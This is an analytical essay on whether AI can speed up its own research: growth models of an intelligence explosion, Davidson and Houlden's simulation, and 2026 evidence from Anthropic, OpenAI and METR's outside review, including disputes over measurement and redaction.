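If each three-month cycle adds the square of the current level of ability, a system that starts at 1 reaches 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 over the first year, and passes 3 million three months later. Its ability is always finite, because only a finite number of cycles fit into any period. If it grew continuously under the same rule, its ability would become infinite after three months.

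Ability can become infinite by a certain date only if infinitely many cycles fit in before it. If the first cycle takes six months and each takes half as long as the last, the total is

$$6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + \dots = 12 \text{ months}$$

Ord proves that under this condition the gain per cycle hardly matters, and adding the same small amount each time is enough. But the cycles have to shrink quickly. If the *n*th cycle took 6/*n* months (6, 3, 2, 1.5 and so on), the total time would grow without limit and ability would stay finite.

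Although no real system will reach infinity, Ord's result matters for forecasts based on *r*. In the earlier example with *r* equal to 2, the fourth doubling of efficiency takes 2.1 months and the fifth takes 1.5. To maintain that pace with three-month cycles, each new generation would have to bring more than one doubling, and the number of doublings per generation would have to keep rising.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycles can become arbitrarily short. The fastest loops, such as an AI system rewriting the program around it, take seconds but improve only a small part of the system, while better pre-training takes months and new chip-making machines take decades. He therefore considers it plausible that an explosion would begin with exponential growth at human speed, accelerate as cycles became shorter, settle into a faster exponential once they could shrink no further, and finally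 level off.

This faster exponential growth could still be overwhelming. If every cycle doubled efficiency and the shortest possible cycle took a month, efficiency would rise 4,096-fold a year. Ord also points out that research running at ten times its former speed would fit a decade of progress into each year, even without speeding up further.

More researchers might not shorten a cycle much. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) observes that a company with twice as many workers and machines can always make twice as many goods by doing everything twice. But research teams gain little by repeating each other's work, so they can go faster only if they can divide the problem between them.

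### How far efficiency could rise

The feedback loop must end once AI is as efficient as it can be. In a paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden estimate that the first AI system able to do all AI research would be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude below that limit. They define the limit by how much better a model could get with the same training compute, rather than by how little compute could match today's models.

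Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations. They suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸, which would make it 10,000 times less efficient at learning than a person. Because both figures are uncertain, they use a range of 100 to 1 million times.

People aren't perfectly efficient learners either, so they then list ways to improve on human learning.

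| Possible improvement | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more experience for a brain of the same size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| No biological limits on wiring and signals | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 |
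| Closer coordination between copies | 3 to 10 |

Multiplied together, these gains come to between 4 and 14 factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden cut the top figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between the AI system and a person gives the final range:

$$(2 + 4) \text{ to } (6 + 10) = 6 \text{ to } 16$$

This estimate depends on a weak comparison with human learning. The figure of 10²⁸ is a guess about a system that doesn't exist, and Davidson used 10²⁹ in his note on retraining. The human figure starts at birth, so it leaves out the evolutionary search that produced the brain.

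The largest item in the table is especially doubtful. It comes from treating the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses as parameters, counting one piece of data for each second of a 30-year life, and applying the Chinchilla rule for language models of about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, the brain has trained on far too little data. But one piece of data per second is an arbitrary choice, since the senses take in perhaps a billion bits per second, and Davidson and Houlden concede that the best ratio for a brain may be completely different.

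Improving the training data is also a problem, because much of today's best data comes from human experts, who can't provide examples of work better than their own. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that AI systems would have to produce better examples themselves and that this would slow self-improvement. It argues that self-improvement would still continue, because reinforcement learning can already produce data of higher quality than humans can.

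There is little historical evidence for the upper end of the range. Davidson and Houlden cite a hundredfold gain in three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2, and say that Epoch AI found no examples of much bigger gains over any period. A gain of sixteen factors of ten would be a hundred trillion times as large as that hundredfold gain.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden put these estimates into a simulation with four uncertain inputs. The simulation starts when AI takes over all AI research, and it keeps the number of chips fixed. Thirty AI systems replace each human researcher. Each system is as capable as the human but thinks 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold.

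| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings in pace when parallel labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is much smaller than 900 because experiment compute stays the same and researchers duplicate one another's work. In Davidson and Houlden's simple formula, 30 times as many researchers make progress 2.8 times as fast, and thinking 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast, for a combined speed-up of 15. Five AI researchers they cite gave answers that imply a speed-up of 10 when asked directly and 28 when asked about each source of improvement separately. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be cautious.

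They assume that software had been doubling every three months. They count any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI system as a doubling, so their rate is faster than most estimates for training efficiency. An eightfold speed-up cuts the first doubling to about 11 days. Later doublings get shorter or longer depending on the returns to research, which fall steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. At the median, the returns drop below 1 a sixth of the way to that limit, and progress then slows.

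In 57% of Davidson and Houlden's simulated runs, at least three years of AI progress took place within one year. In 18%, at least ten years did. A "year of progress" means the amount of progress made in a year at the recent pace. They assume software and growing compute contributed equally to that pace, so with compute fixed, software has to advance by six years' worth to produce three years of progress. Three years is about the time between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT.

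Allowing for retraining barely changed the results, partly because longer training runs also make any slowdown in progress more gradual. A version of the simulation that started earlier, with AI gradually taking over research, raised the chance of ten years' progress in one year from 17% to 32%, mostly because it used more favourable values for the returns and for the distance to the limit.

Like Tadepalli's 49%, these percentages depend on the chosen ranges, which Davidson and Houlden set partly by guesswork. For example, they reached the median return of 1.2 by adjusting a measured value of 1.4 up to 4 and then back down. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say that readers should take at most one significant figure seriously. Even one significant figure may be too precise for the chance of ten years' progress, because that estimate changed so much between versions.

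Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are much more sceptical. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they dispute the popular view that AI will change the economy mainly by automating research. They also doubt that software alone could raise efficiency even tenfold before a shortage of compute stopped the acceleration. In the passage Forethought quotes, they draw on an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4.

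Much of the disagreement depends on the value of that exponent, ρ. Davidson and Houlden set ρ to 0, so their simulation has no ceiling on the pace of research. With ρ at −0.4 and equal weights, the ceiling would be 5.7 times the starting pace, which is lower than their median speed-up on the first day. Erdil and Barnett have no measurement from AI research to support the manufacturing figure, and Whitfill and Wu's results are too unstable to replace it.

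Davidson thinks a ρ of 0 is probably a bit too high. Taking compute bottlenecks into account, he estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. At the simulation's recent rate of tenfold a year, a 100,000-fold increase would take five years.

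## Observations inside AI companies

Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts when AI does all the research at an AI company. No company is known to have reached that point, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their research AI already does, and METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data. Four measures are easy to confuse: how much code AI writes, how much more each employee gets done, how fast the company's models improve, and how fast its algorithms become more efficient. A large rise in one can accompany a small rise in the next.

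### Code

Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged (accepted into the company's shared version) in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, as quoted by Tom's Hardware. Anthropic counted lines of code and called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because a line count measures quantity rather than quality.

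The two figures are consistent. If engineers had kept writing as much code by hand as before and Claude had written the rest, Claude's share would be seven eighths, or about 88%. But neither figure measures how much sooner the next model will arrive.

Suppose that an improvement to a model takes an engineer four weeks. Two go on writing code, and two go on choosing the idea, waiting for experiments and working out what the results mean. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the job takes

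$$\frac{2}{8} + 2 = 2.25 \text{ weeks}$$

which is only 1.8 times as fast as before. If coding originally took a share *s* of the time, the general formula is

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-s) + s/8}$$

| Share of time spent coding | Speed-up if coding is 8 times as fast | Speed-up if coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 2.9 | 4 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 10 |

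The engineer in the example finishes 1.8 times as many improvements, so if each took as much code as before, total code would rise 1.8 times, not eight times. A commenter on a post by the METR researcher Thomas Kwa argues that if coding used to take half the time and the other work is a strict bottleneck, code output can at most double. By the same reasoning, an eightfold rise is possible only if coding took at least seven eighths of the engineers' time. Otherwise, each improvement must now come with more code than before, about 4.5 times as much in the example.

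People disagree about how much that extra code speeds up research. Kwa thinks the eightfold figure makes it plausible that AI has more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers, though he notes that others at METR disagree. Code can partly replace other work. A researcher who can set up ten experiments in an afternoon has less need to think hard about which one to run. If code and other work have equal weight and each can partly replace the other (the case in the last section where ρ is 0), eight times as much code with the same amount of other work speeds up progress by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If code has a weight of one third, the speed-up is 2. A commenter under the post describes a worse outcome, in which a team tests more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often.

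### Research tasks

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the index will be too high if they tend to overrate Claude's part in a project.

If Claude's 26% took no human time and the staff spent all their hours on the other 74%, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time.

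The speed of the rise has attracted more attention than its level. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the rest of the work is no harder to hand over than the first quarter of the work was. Companies presumably hand over the easiest work first, so these dates seem too early.

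In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. The success rate alone therefore doesn't show how much human labour the agents saved. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and claims "strong progress" towards it.

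### Individual productivity

Employees' estimates are much higher than any of these figures, and much less reliable. Anthropic used a staff survey to support the section on automated research in its February 2026 Risk Report. In a May review, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it. METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the claims cover only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so they don't apply to the later Claude Mythos Preview.

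Anthropic staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues used this figure in their calculation but thought it was too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, if the figure were literally true, Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having no AI but getting four hours of work from every technical employee in each hour, including thinking, writing and meetings. The essay describes this as very unlikely.

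By October the self-reported figure had reached 12, about double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. It came from informal Slack polls and interviews. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain is not the same as the company's.

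Even if the figure of 12 were right, the company as a whole could be moving much less than 12 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden's simple formula for extra researchers turns 12 times as much labour into a speed-up of

$$12^{0.3} \approx 2.1$$

This is close to what METR later estimated for the company. The match is weak evidence, because the exponent is partly guesswork and the Slack poll is even less reliable, but it shows that a twelvefold answer in the poll is consistent with the company having only doubled its pace.

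### Anthropic's estimates of its own pace

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) adds that the company had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered improvement.

Anthropic also had a private version of the same report, which METR read. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version's central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered it "plausible" that the overall figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

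In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's opinion that the public version of the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

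In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of its pace, but its published estimates were rising slowly. thezvi cites a speed-up of at least 1.5x in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7x in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5.

Some of these numbers compare research done with AI to the same research done without it, and others compare the present with the past. Either comparison can give the larger number. If a company hires more people, it can beat its past pace without AI. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI might double the speed of research but leave the company only slightly faster than it was two years earlier.

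### METR's assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, compares the pace of AI R&D at Anthropic with its past pace. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and examined data on unreleased models, training compute, headcount, and spending on AI agents. It took no payment from Anthropic, though the company supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

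The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani quote METR's paraphrase that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

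Much of the evidence for this comes from unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three such models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Adding the newest internal scores raised the estimate from the 1.7 in the Haiku documentation to 1.9.

Most METR staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. They disagreed among themselves, though, and wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR's statistical estimate is 1.9, but Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other companies.

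Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two readings of the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores are misleading. Outsiders can't easily tell which reading is right, but if the first is, a good part of the acceleration would disappear.

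The shape of the curve is also disputed. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that the data fit a jump when Claude Mythos appeared, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR argues against a jump alone. The difference matters for a feedback loop because a single jump, perhaps from moving to a larger class of model, raises the average for that year without making later gains come faster. So few models have appeared since the jump that it is hard to tell a somewhat steeper line from a much steeper one.

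#### Causes

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is probably the most useful finding about software's role, since more compute is the usual explanation for better models. But the result comes from a company that kept scaling up its training compute, so it doesn't show what would happen with a fixed stock of chips.

By METR's estimate, about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, though it calls this very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. The percentage applies to the acceleration and not to the whole of Anthropic's progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. Without AI, the pace would then have been 1.18, so AI made progress about

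$$\frac{1.9}{1.18} \approx 1.6$$

times as fast as it would otherwise have been. On this reading, Anthropic could have doubled its historical pace while AI fell short of doubling the speed of its research. If, on the other hand, progress would have slowed without AI because ideas were getting harder to find, AI would deserve credit for more than the entire acceleration.

AI contributed mainly by assisting people. Anthropic's staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions weren't the main source of the speed-up, although METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, summarised the finding in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. People are still needed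 at the important steps, so this loop is far from the fully automated one in most of the growth models.

#### Bottlenecks

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next twelve months, and it inferred a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it isn't confident in its current view.

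METR wasn't worried about experiment compute, the main point of contention between Davidson and his critics in the last section, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that judgment. Anthropic might have had plenty of chips, which would not be evidence about progress with hardware held fixed, or its researchers might have learned to get by with smaller experiments, which would be good evidence for Davidson's view.

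#### Redactions

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from it. In the public version, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still state its highest-level conclusions freely and say where they depended on redacted evidence.

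McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and show others how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities.

The argument about a roadmap is reasonable, but hiding the evidence has a serious drawback. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. For now, readers can examine the 1.9 figure to some extent, but they mostly have to take the 80% figure and the missing bottlenecks on trust.

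### Objections to the evidence

Before METR's assessment, the obvious complaint was that Anthropic was assessing its own progress. Tom's Hardware noted in June that the company's figures were self-reported, unaudited and released days after it had filed to go public. By November, Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest stock-market listing ever, and investors presumably welcome reports that progress is speeding up.

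METR's work partly addresses this. Outsiders who took no fee examined Anthropic's internal data and formed their own view. They also concluded that Anthropic's public report in August had understated the acceleration, whereas a company that only wanted to impress investors would have overstated it. However, Anthropic supplied the data, decided what to withhold and chose what the public could read. Most of the evidence behind the review is therefore secret, which limits how much it improves on having no outside check.

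Anthropic's September finding of no sustained doubling is harder to dismiss. With the newer internal models, the central estimate is closer to two, but METR's interval still starts at 1.5, and a year is a short time for judging whether a speed-up is sustained. The estimate still surprised well-informed people. thezvi notes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

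A more serious problem is that the index favours tasks that a computer or another language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. AI companies can train on enormous numbers of automatically graded tasks, so one would expect scores on those to rise fastest.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, believes that the gap between graded tasks and real work is widening. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he looks at data on how OpenAI and Google employees use AI. The length of the tasks that AI could do inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's time-horizon trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published the same detail. So Anthropic may have accelerated while OpenAI didn't, or both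 may have improved quickly on tests and slowly at work. METR's assessment doesn't show which is true, because it covers one company and a graded index.

Later evidence from METR doesn't settle the question either. On 20 November, METR published evaluations of public models, which anyone can check without access to Anthropic's files. The full title of the post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

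#### The strength of the loop

In September, Naam raised a separate objection. He calculated that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than it was to produce an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues also found the feedback too weak, but by a much smaller margin. They found that research productivity rose 9% for each point on the index, below the threshold of 15%.

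Their threshold gives a sense of what Naam's factor would mean. A loop 5 to 10 times too weak would raise productivity by 1.5% to 3% a point. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that comes to

$$1.015^{16} \approx 1.3 \quad\text{to}\quad 1.03^{16} \approx 1.6$$

Someone who believes AI has made researchers 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, rather than the four times Anthropic's staff reported, can conclude from that alone that the self-improvement loop is far from the threshold. The disagreement is mostly about this productivity estimate, and surveys won't resolve it.

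METR's figures don't directly settle the question. Its 80% figure implies a speed-up of about 1.6, but this doesn't clearly support Naam. It describes the pace of the whole company, which depends on compute and the difficulty of the remaining ideas as well as on productivity, and it covers a later period with better models. A doubled pace is also equally consistent with a one-off speed-up and the start of an acceleration. Distinguishing them would require measuring whether each new model adds more to the pace than the one before.

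### Faster capability growth and efficiency

None of these observations measure algorithmic efficiency. Even if capability grew twice as fast and training compute didn't accelerate, concluding that efficiency grew faster would require strong assumptions, as the arithmetic shows.

According to dprkay, the recent trend on METR's chart is about 29 points a year, so the earlier trend was about 15. Suppose Anthropic's index has the same scale as Epoch AI's, so that each doubling of effective compute adds 4.5 points, the figure from Cunningham and colleagues. Suppose also that Anthropic's training compute grew 4.1-fold a year throughout both periods, like that of notable models in general.

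| | Before October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Index points a year | 15 | 29 |
| Doublings of effective compute a year | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 10-fold | 87-fold |
| Yearly efficiency gain, after dividing by 4.1 | 2.5-fold | 21-fold |
| Halving time for the compute needed | 9 months | under 3 months |

The first column is unremarkable and close to Tadepalli's pooled estimate, but the second would be astonishing. Compute growth stays the same in this calculation, so efficiency has to supply all of the extra points, and a doubling on the index means more than three times as many efficiency doublings a year.

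It is more likely that some of the extra points came from sources other than a general efficiency gain. Developers can collect training data suited to the tasks on the index, move compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, or let a model use more inference compute on each question. Any of these can raise a score by several points without much reducing the compute needed for other abilities. The conversion rate of 4.5 points per doubling is also based on past models and may no longer hold. If a doubling now adds more points on this kind of test, the implied efficiency gain is smaller.

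The inference also fails in the other direction. A company could double its efficiency and use the gain to serve customers with fewer chips, which would leave its capability index unchanged.

Anthropic could measure efficiency directly by working out how much less compute it would now need to train a model as good as one from October 2025, on a range of tasks that includes some it hasn't tuned for. It already keeps roughly similar records. The list of data that METR saw, which thezvi reproduces, includes historical figures on algorithmic efficiency in pre-training and reinforcement learning, along with improvements in inference efficiency, data efficiency and chip use. The public report gives only that summary because Anthropic redacted the detailed description.
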